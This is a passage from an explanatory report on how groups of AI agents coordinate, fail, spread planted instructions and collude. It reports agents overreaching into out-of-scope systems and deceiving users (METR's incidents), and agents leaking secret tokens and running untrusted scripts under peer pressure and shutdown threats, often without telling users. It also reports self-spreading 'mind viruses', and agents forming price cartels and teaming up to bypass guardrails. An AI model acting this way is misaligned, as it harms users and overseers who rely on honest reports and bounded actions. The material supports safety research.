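| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models behaved differently in the same set-up, so the set-up alone did not cause the behaviour. The exact percentages are less reliable, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, and every model that did severe harm in the hacking exercise had correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way. Still, although a configuration error mainly determines whether an agent can reach a real system, whether the agent continues once it gets there depends a good deal on the model.

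### METR's 44 incidents

The cases so far are individual stories. The best-known collection of such stories is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It began as part of an assessment of risks at AI companies in February and March 2026.

Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of models' abilities. METR chose them from more than 100 solutions it had identified as cheating, taking the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search. Of these, 21 are from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three are from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

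METR graded each incident for overreach and for deception, meaning steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide its actions. The grades depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

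METR does not know how many runs the 44 incidents came from, so the count cannot be turned into a rate. Anthropic supplied most of the public incidents, but that may only be because it published more detail, so the list does not show which company's models behave worst. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld more serious cases. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that California has since alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but made only 27 of those cases public.

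Even when the number of runs is known, the rate depends heavily on which runs one includes. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found six runs in three incidents, or roughly one run in 23,500. In the simulated hacking exercise, where the only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The useful figure would be how often agents in normal use face an impossible task, unclear permission and a way out, which Anthropic says it does not know.

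Studies of everyday work have a different weakness. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Vaughan, 2026) describes research by Tang and colleagues on 20,574 sessions with coding agents across 1,639 software projects. Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown when the developer corrected, rejected or overrode the agent. Because the total number of sessions is known, the count can be turned into a rate, but it misses anything the developer failed to notice and includes simple mistakes as well as overreach.

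### Agents with an open-ended goal

All the agents in these cases had a definite task, and most had a result that someone could check. In the AI Village, the agents could also choose the goal, and they made the harmless, even unambitious, choice of an interactive story and an event to celebrate it.

The agents' subtasks still went wrong in a familiar way. They needed guests for an event, and addresses to invite them. Once they believed the imaginary contact list was real, they treated its absence as an obstacle and made recovering it a subtask. They kept trying even after people corrected them, so the test for a mistaken subtask can fail when an agent trusts its own earlier records over what people tell it.

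An open-ended goal may put less pressure on an agent to break rules. A capture-the-flag exercise has one right answer, and an agent that cannot find it must either stop or look elsewhere. The Village agents could still hold their event, even though they attracted far fewer guests than they had aimed for. This explanation is speculative, because the Village agents were also less capable than Mythos 5 and worked where the organisers could step in.

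So far, evidence from more capable models suggests the same. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond their assigned exercises, and in some cases the models tried to stop. METR reported in June 2026 that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

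## How groups of agents divide work, and where coordination fails

An agent that works alone has a single record of the job. When several agents share the work, each has only part of the record and depends on messages for the rest, so the job can fail even if every agent does its own part well.

### Who holds the plan

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a hierarchy of agents in a commercial product, Claude's research feature. When a user asks a question, an orchestrator makes a plan and saves it in a separate memory, because its prompt loses text once it passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The orchestrator then starts several subagents, which search in parallel without having the whole plan and send back condensed findings.

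Information can get lost in both directions between an orchestrator and its subagents. Early versions of Anthropic's orchestrator gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

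When a subagent reports to the orchestrator, it leaves out most of what it has read. Suppose the history society's speaker-finding subagent learns that one historian uses a wheelchair but reports only that four people have accepted. The orchestrator might then book a hall with stairs. Anthropic recommends letting subagents save their full work in files and send the orchestrator a reference to it. In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator also waits for each batch of subagents to finish, so it cannot step in partway through to correct one that has misunderstood its task.

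The quality of the plan can matter more than the ability of the subagents. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested combinations of small models of different sizes on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. When an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could reason before acting, it scored about 23 whether its subagents had 1.7 billion parameters or 32 billion.

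When agents work as peers, none of them has the whole plan unless they write one together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of peers on 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents could message each other at any time but worked on separate copies of the code, so neither could see the other's changes. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

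Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced clashes between edits, but pairs that could communicate succeeded no more often than pairs that could not. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's work did not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% communication broke down, for example when a direct question went unanswered.

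*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken, so the 25% success rate is probably too low. But broken tasks should lower a single agent's score as much as a pair's, so they don't easily explain the gap between the two.

### When a group does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of group across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test, with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, orchestrators with subagents scored 80.8% higher than single agents, because one subagent could study company filings while another read the news. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents.

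Some groups did badly because they divided work that did not need dividing. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. In a group, an orchestrator assigned each of these steps to a different subagent, and the group spent much of its budget on messages. Averaged over all the tests, groups scored about the same as single agents.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination errors caused. Compared with a single agent, their estimate was 17.2 times as high for agents that worked independently, 7.8 times for peers and 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator, which can check results before combining them. However, groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and the measure did not significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other factors.

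A group may also do better because it uses more tokens. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. However, multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

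### Searching for software flaws

The search for software flaws mentioned earlier, in which 45 agents shared a forum, shows how hard it is to isolate the benefit of communication. Anthropic gave each agent a virtual machine and the same instruction to search 15 projects, and a separate agent decided which of the reported flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. The results for Mythos Preview were:

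| Search | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Swarm, core directories only | About 133 | 27 million | About 4.9 |
| Independent agents, core directories | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable, although the swarm was three times as efficient overall. Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core directories, the folders that hold its main code, while the swarm could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside those folders. When only flaws in the core directories are counted, the swarm was about 1.5 times as efficient. Chance could explain much of that difference, since the independent agents found only 21 flaws. The core-only figure may also slightly understate the swarm's efficiency, because it includes the tokens that the swarm spent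 elsewhere.

Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from the freedom to choose where to look. The forum may have helped the agents choose well, since they built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To test this, Anthropic would have needed a group that could search anywhere but had no forum. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common. The swarm missed nine that the independent agents found, so someone securing the software would benefit from using both.

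### Building a game together

Agents searching for flaws barely depend on one another, because a flaw that one misses does not spoil another's work. Agents building a single product depend on one another much more. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed each change as a pull request, which became part of the game only when someone merged it into the main version.

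Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the swarm merged and how much the agents worked on the same files. An agent's code-sharing score for a file is the proportion of that file that other agents wrote. Its overall score is an average across files, weighted towards files where the agent wrote a larger share. Suppose an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another. Its scores for the two files are 0.1 and 0.9, but its overall score is 0.18 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), because it did most of its work on a file that it mostly wrote itself.

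| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Very few in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, as agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Higher than in the other models that merged most of their work |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, but both left most of them unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly working together. That can be a sensible way to divide a job, but it would not help when two agents have to change the same file. All the games were bad, even when the merge rate was high. Their interfaces were confusing, and they moved too fast for any human player to follow.

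The instructions made little difference, even in the version with a CEO. One possible reason is that the CEO's authority existed only in the prompt, whereas software controls how an orchestrator creates subagents and receives their results. Work by Du and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They had agents turn recurring problems into rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes code that others rely on. On tests of the finished software, new agents scored 25.4% without the rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

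### Identical agents making identical choices

Copies of one model vary much less than people in a group usually do, so they are more likely to all make the same mistake at once. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

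Agents that repeatedly request a limited resource can bring a system to a halt. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place in the queue about 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The queue could fail without any agent intending it to. Asking often is a reasonable way to get a job accepted if few others do it, but the harm came from many agents doing so. An inspector reading one agent's instructions would find an ordinary request to get a job done. However, this result comes from a single run, and limiting each agent's requests would presumably have prevented the worst of the harm.

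Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. It also suggests a central forum where agents can agree on shared practices. A forum alone may not be enough, though. When Anthropic asked a swarm to create impressive things, agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

### Facts that stay with one agent

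The agents in the queue could not coordinate, but a group can also fail after a full discussion. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when members share facts that they alone know. Anthropic gave these tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. It ran 400 episodes for each model.

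Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes. Groups running the other models were right in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Those groups did worse than random guessing, which would have been right half the time.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap with 15 models from other developers. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. The facts they share make a route over a bridge look safe. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only another knows that a dam is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, so each agent has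 to mention a fact that may not seem important.

The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything at the start, and accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a less drastic method, each agent first shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. This raised accuracy to between 73% and 80% for the three models tested.

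People have the same trouble. On three of these tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The agents' low scores show that a vote can hide what one member knows, but not how often groups fail in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues built the tasks so that no agent could succeed without information from the others. If only one agent in a group has read that a system is out of scope, the others might go ahead for the same reason, though neither experiment tested this.

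### Whether better models make better teams

Coordination may not improve as fast as a model's other abilities, so developers can't count on better models to fix these problems. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 41 models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Between the first and third generations of Qwen, the scores of models with about 8 billion parameters rose from 0.23 to 0.64 on ordinary tests such as mathematics and programming, but only from 0.44 to 0.55 on tests of understanding other people's beliefs and emotions. Scores for planning with others stayed roughly flat, between 0.2 and 0.35, over most of the generations tested.

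These results are limited evidence about agents because the models answered written questions about coordination and never worked with another agent, and the newest models date from 2025. Hu and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on ordinary tests tended to plan better with others, although models with similar scores varied widely. Their results therefore support the claim that teamwork improves, but more slowly than other abilities.

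Tests in which models do interact also suggest that teamwork is partly a separate skill. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that models that did well alone did worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave one agent both halves of the information that a pair would have had to combine. Across 11 models, coordination accounted for 80% to 86% of the gap between solo and paired work, and the difficulty of combining the information accounted for the rest. A change to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the lost performance.

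A buyer who chooses models for a team by their individual scores may choose badly. *Compositional RL* (2026) found no significant correlation between individual scores and performance in collaboration among large open models or among commercial ones. However, strong models may have such similar scores that a real relationship is hard to detect.

Newer models have improved on some of these failures. Mythos 5 did far better than other Claude models at bringing out hidden facts, and Sonnet 5 could merge most of its work while sharing files. This fits Hammond and colleagues' prediction that miscoordination will ease as models improve. Anthropic, however, concludes that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence. Its results do not settle the question, because newer models may also have had more training for group work.

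Better organisation can help without a new model. On 47 CooperBench tasks, using the same model throughout, a single agent completed 26 and ordinary pairs completed fewer. Pairs using the enforced rules that Du and colleagues developed completed 28. That lead is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but it suggests that the usual loss from working in pairs is avoidable. There is less reason for optimism about identical choices. A more capable model could still make the same choice in every copy, and Anthropic reported no comparison between older and newer models for the branch names or the flooded queue.

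## How instructions, errors and bad behaviour spread between agents

A group of agents can fail when one of them withholds a fact or when one passes on an instruction, an error or bad behaviour. Developers label the sources in an agent's prompt and train models to give some sources more weight, but the model still has to classify each sentence as an order, a fact or a stranger's opinion.

Relaying a message makes that judgement harder. Suppose somebody hides a sentence on a hall's website that tells visiting agents to recommend the hall. The history society's subagent reads the page, obeys the sentence and reports that this hall is the best choice. The orchestrator hasn't seen the website. It sees only its own subagent's recommendation, which doesn't show that a stranger's instruction led to it.

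Training may also make agents more likely to obey one another. A model trained to work as a subagent learns to carry out whatever an orchestrator asks. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents.

### Four things that spread

False information can spread without any attack. Suppose a subagent misreads the price of a hall as £200 instead of £2,000. Even if every other agent does its job properly, the orchestrator will build its budget on the error, and the agent that invites speakers may promise money the society doesn't have.

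A planted instruction to take some action is more dangerous if it includes a request to pass the instruction on, because each agent that obeys then finds the attacker's next victim.

Agents can influence a peer by example, without asking it to do anything. An agent may see others skip a check and conclude that skipping it is acceptable. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, one agent cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as grounds for carrying on.

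Something in agents' shared environment can cause what looks like contagion, even though nothing passes between them. If ten societies' agents consult a directory that overstates the size of a hall, all ten may overbook it without exchanging a message. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) similarly distinguishes between misalignment that agents pick up from one another and misalignment that comes from their environment or from another model's training data.

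The remedies differ too. Checking a claim against a second source can stop a wrong price, but it won't stop a bad example, because a second source would confirm that the other agents are skipping the check. Closing the channels between agents would stop the example from spreading but would not affect the directory.

### When spread grows

Epidemiologists use a threshold to describe how a disease spreads, and the same idea works for agents. If each affected agent reaches n others, and a fraction p of those adopt the behaviour, then each affected agent produces R = np new ones on average. Each round of spread is larger than the last while R is above 1, and the spread dies out when R is below 1. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent condition that an idea tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others.

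The numbers in this table are invented. Each row starts with one affected agent in a very large population.

| Situation | n | p | R | New cases in the first four rounds | Average total, including the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 10 | 30% | 3 | 3, 9, 27, 81 | Grows until unaffected agents run short |
| Fewer links | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | 10 |
| Lower adoption | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 2 |

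When R is below 1, the average total number of affected agents is 1/(1 − R). Cutting each agent's links from ten to three stops the growth but still leaves an average of ten affected agents. Lowering adoption to 5% reduces that average to two, even with all ten links kept.

Developers can also protect some of the agents. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) models the chance that a protected agent blocks an attempt to infect it. If a share c of the agents has protection that blocks a fraction e of attempts, the formula becomes R = np(1 − ce). In the original network, protection that blocks 90% of attempts would have to cover about three-quarters of the agents to bring R below 1.

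The model treats all agents as average, so it misses the difference between a network where everyone writes to ten colleagues and one where a single agent writes to hundreds. It assumes that each contact has the same effect, although an agent might ignore one peer and follow five. It doesn't apply to a faulty directory, which can affect every agent in one step even if n is zero. It also omits time, harm, the recovery of agents and changes to messages as they travel. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the problem as an epidemic with recovery and mutation.

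### Believing a false report

Anthropic tested how well a single agent copes with a source that lies. In each episode, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not observe directly. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

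As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the agents with a simple rule of trusting every report and a rule of ignoring the liar once contradictions expose it. Newer models came closer to the second rule, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario.

These results concern how easily an agent adopts an error, which is p in the formula. They don't show whether the error would spread further, because the agent had no one to pass it to. The test also favoured the agent, because three of its four sources were honest and it could compare them. An orchestrator that assigns one subagent to each topic has no overlapping reports to compare.

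Making agents more suspicious would not be enough. In the hidden-profile tests described earlier, groups failed partly because agents gave too little weight to a fact that only one member knew. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would worsen this problem while reducing the other. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that a model can get better at telling whom to trust without trusting everybody less.

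### Pressure from other agents

Agents exert a stronger kind of influence when they demand something in return for help. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each agent held a secret token and had written instructions not to share it. It also had access to a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but they would help only if it gave them the token and ran an installation script.

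Across 181 trials, the agents posted the token in 15% of runs and ran the untrusted script in 24%. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. The pressure clearly mattered, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of having many peers, because the 24 peers also offered a bargain. One helpful stranger offering the same bargain might have been nearly as persuasive. AE Studio did not report whether the agents that gave in went on to press others, so, as with the lying scout, the test measures adoption more than spread.

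The overall percentages don't show how much the models differed. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. The tests included nine models, but content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so those two have no complete score.

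Agents were more likely to run the script when told that another agent would replace them if they failed (34%, compared with 19% without the threat). In another 49 runs, the instructions did not mention the forum. Agents still opened it in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%, but they posted the token in only three and ran the script in five. A stuck agent may therefore look for help unprompted and encounter the pressure there.

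Few of the agents volunteered what they had done. Of the 43 that shared the token, eight told their users without prompting, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. (Both totals exceed 15% and 24% of 181, so they probably include runs from other versions of the test.) Routinely asking agents about this at the end of each job would have exposed nearly all of these breaches, but the token would already have been public.

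Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that the company Emergence AI ran eight simulations and found that agents could also easily team up to get round safety limits. Eight simulations are too few to give a good estimate of how often this happens.

### Ideas that copy themselves

Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, followed planted "mind viruses" through several agents in a row. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to adopt it and pass it on. They had a model rewrite candidate messages over many generations and kept those that spread best. The results therefore show what a patient attacker might achieve, but are weaker evidence of what agents would come up with unaided.

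In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project. One of them carried an idea and could act only by sending the others private messages. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. An agent counted as infected only if, at the end, its notes to itself clearly advocated the idea.

Whale welfare and other harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents abandoned their work, and agents commonly discussed converting or excluding agents that had not joined them. Seriously harmful actions were rare. The agents tried to probe the cloud system around their sandbox in only one of 20 trials.

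For larger networks, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a chain of brief meetings between two agents. After each meeting, an agent lost its record of the conversation and kept only its files. They planted requests for specific actions, from leaving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The place where an agent stored the request made a large difference:

| Where the affected agent kept the request | Share of attempts | Next agent became infected | Affected agent failed to pass it on | Next agent did not adopt it |
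|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a file that the scaffold adds to the agent's standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The two success rates average about 50% when weighted by their share of attempts. On these figures, R would pass 1 once each affected agent met more than two others. If agents could keep the request only in ordinary files, each would have to meet about six others. A developer could therefore slow the spread considerably by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions, mostly because more agents would forget to pass the request on.

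Ideas also changed as they spread. One began as a claim that agents depend on American technology and became an observation about the Linux system they ran on. The altered version spread just as well, so an idea can spread without keeping the content its inventor intended. The messages that stayed intact generally included an instruction to copy them word for word.

### Why this kind of spread is currently easy to stop

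Papadopoulos and colleagues made an agent almost completely immune to self-spreading ideas by adding a paragraph warning about them to its standing instructions. Further rounds of rewriting did not produce a message that overcame the warning. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the planted text, so the protection could also spread.

Agents with a task were also less likely to spread the request than idle ones, mainly because the work distracted them. Agents were more suspicious when they believed a message came from a social network. On a local copy of Moltbook, the same search found no message that spread by persuasion alone. The researchers found several attempts to spread mind viruses on the real Moltbook but no evidence of great success. They conclude that mind viruses are a real but limited risk.

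That is good evidence that a bad idea will not always spread through a large group of agents. It is weaker evidence about future models, because more capable models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action requests as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anderson also suggests caution because researchers may find it hard to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in a real swarm.

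The warning also described the threat it worked against. AE Studio's agents also had a clear written rule to protect a token, but it did not prepare them for a crowd of agents offering help in exchange for the token. A warning about self-copying ideas would probably do little against a wrong price, which nobody has asked the agent to spread.

### Influence that a filter would miss

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied an influence that is much harder to describe in a warning. Language models can have hidden associations between things that seem unrelated. For example, mentioning a particular number can make a model more likely to name a particular animal. The researchers tried all three-digit numbers on a single agent and chose those with the strongest effects.

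They then arranged six agents in a chain and told the first to favour one of these numbers and promote it. After the conversation, they asked each agent about its favourite animal. The agents named the target animal, such as a lion, more often than before the conversation. The effect weakened with each step but persisted along the chain. Fewer than 1% of the conversations mentioned the animal, and the researchers excluded them.

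Numbers chosen at random also raised the rate, so some of the increase came from the conversation itself. This makes random numbers a more informative comparison than an agent that had no conversation. In a second experiment, Weckbecker and colleagues used numbers linked to wrong answers on a test of common misconceptions, and found that influencing one agent this way could make others less truthful.

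A filter for harmful instructions would find none in these messages, and rewording them might not remove the influence. The agent could not easily refuse either, because the messages contain no request to like lions or answer falsely.

The danger is still mostly theoretical. The experiments used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The associations also differ between models, so a group that mixes models might stop the spread. The number was visible in the conversation, and a person might well wonder why an agent kept praising it. In a one-way chain, each agent reaches only one other, so R cannot exceed 1 and the experiment could not have shown growing spread. The machine learning conference ICML lists *Thought Virus* with a subtitle about "subliminal biases" instead of "viral misalignment", and the ICML wording describes the results better.

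### The layout of the group

The formula suggests that fewer links are safer, and the programming experiment partly supports this. Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the infected agent could write to only one other agent, which then had to write to the rest.

A peer's bad example may spread more easily when each agent sees only a few others. If one agent out of twenty breaks a rule, agents that can see the whole group can tell that this is unusual. But an agent with only two neighbours, one of which breaks the rule, sees half of its peers breaking it. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* cites a 1993 game theory result by Ellison, who found that an inferior strategy can take over a network quickly through contact between neighbours alone.

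More links between agents can spread a false report further, but they can also bring more corrections of it. Researchers have not settled which effect is stronger. Weckbecker and colleagues cite the same earlier study both for the claim that dense networks spread errors less than sparse ones and for the opposite claim.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, examined how the organisation of a group affects its response to a harmful request from a user. They compared 13 arrangements on browser, desktop and programming tasks. Most of the groups were more vulnerable than a single agent, but no arrangement was safest everywhere. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

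| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful programming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% |
| Orchestrator directing one agent step by step | 3% | 25% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38% | 25.6% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31% | 17.5% |

With two specialists, the group completed 3.8 times as many harmful browser tasks as a single agent, although it was about equally good at harmless ones. This may be because each specialist receives only a small step, such as clicking a button, and cannot see the purpose of the whole task. But the group also refused less often at the planning stage, in 40% of cases compared with 75% for the single agent. The orchestrator could see the whole request, so perhaps the model had learned to refuse to perform harmful actions more reliably than to refuse to delegate them.

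In this experiment, a bad instruction enters at the top and reaches the specialists in pieces, so the experiment does not measure spread between peers. No arrangement completed more than 2% of the harmless desktop tasks, so the desktop results are weak evidence about capable agents.

### Many agents affected at once

Changing the links between agents cannot prevent a failure that comes from their surroundings. Anderson gives the example of an AI company whose agents all work in the same code repository. If some text there leads one agent to misbehave, it may have the same effect on every copy that reads it. If, hypothetically, 1,000 agents read the text and 5% act on it, 50 agents misbehave without influencing one another.

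Anderson argues that developers underestimate this risk. Assessors may find that a model has no lasting harmful goals and conclude that its copies are unlikely to turn against their users together. But the copies could still do so without a common plan if they all react badly to the same text. A monitor running the same model might also read the text and fail in the same way, so Anderson recommends monitoring with a different model, preferably from a different family.

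## Conflict and collusion between agents

An agent that can predict another agent's reactions and send it messages can use both abilities to make a deal or to win a fight. Which it does depends largely on the goals people have given the agents. The agents of two competing sellers both earn more if neither cuts its price, so they have a reason to collude at their customers' expense. Two agents told to rebuild the same program in different ways have a reason to fight, because they cannot both succeed.

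### When a price cartel can last

Economists often start with the Bertrand model, a simple model of competition. In it, n sellers offer the same product, each unit costs every seller 10, and all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Sellers that tie for the lowest price split the customers equally.

If the sellers compete only once, the price falls to cost. At any higher price, say 12, one seller could charge 11.99 and take the whole market instead of a share of it. Its rivals can do the same, so the undercutting stops only at about 10, where a further cut would cause a loss.

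Sellers that compete repeatedly can punish one that breaks a price agreement. Suppose three sellers agree to charge 12, which earns them a total profit of 600 per round, or 200 each. A seller that charges 11.99 gets almost the full 600 for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and none of them makes a profit again.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much future profit is worth today. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this: a profit of 100 in the next round is worth 100δ now. If the total profit per round is P, a seller that keeps to the agreement earns P/n in every round, which is worth

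(P/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = P / (n(1 − δ)).

Cheating earns about P once. The cartel lasts if P / (n(1 − δ)) is at least P, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. P cancels out, so an agreement on a high price is as stable as one on a low price, at least up to the price a monopolist would choose. δ can also be read as the chance of another round, in which case three sellers must expect to play at least three rounds in total, and eight sellers at least eight.

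This result assumes that rivals notice cheating after one round and never cooperate again. If they take k rounds to notice, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so a delay of two rounds raises the threshold for three sellers from 0.67 to 0.82. A cartel is also weaker if the price war ends after a fixed number of rounds, because the war has to last more than n − 1 rounds to deter anyone. A known final round weakens the cartel further, because nobody can punish cheating in that round. Every seller should therefore cheat in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

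When software resets prices every hour, profit in the next round is worth almost as much as profit now, so the discount factor δ is close to 1 and even eight sellers could easily meet the condition. But meeting the condition only shows that a cartel can last. The sellers still have to agree on a price and trust one another, and exchanging messages helps with both.

### Pricing with and without a private channel

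Anthropic ran this game with three to eight agents, each of which paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One pointed out that a price war would reduce everyone's margin and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. The offer to divide up the niches was also a form of collusion, since sellers with separate customers have little need to agree on a price.

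The version without a private channel, in which agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, is harder to interpret. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but fully competing sellers would also charge identical prices, close to cost. Anthropic does not report how far prices were above the cost of 10, which would distinguish collusion from competition. If the margin was large, closing private channels would do little to protect customers, because a public price list already lets every seller see immediately when a rival undercuts the shared price.

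In another of Anthropic's games, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Although the agents could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Copies of one model may therefore cooperate or defect as a group. The members of a cartel also face a prisoner's dilemma, and if they all defected, customers would benefit.

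### Cartels and broken deals in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has built a longer and messier version of the same problem. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that underperformed.

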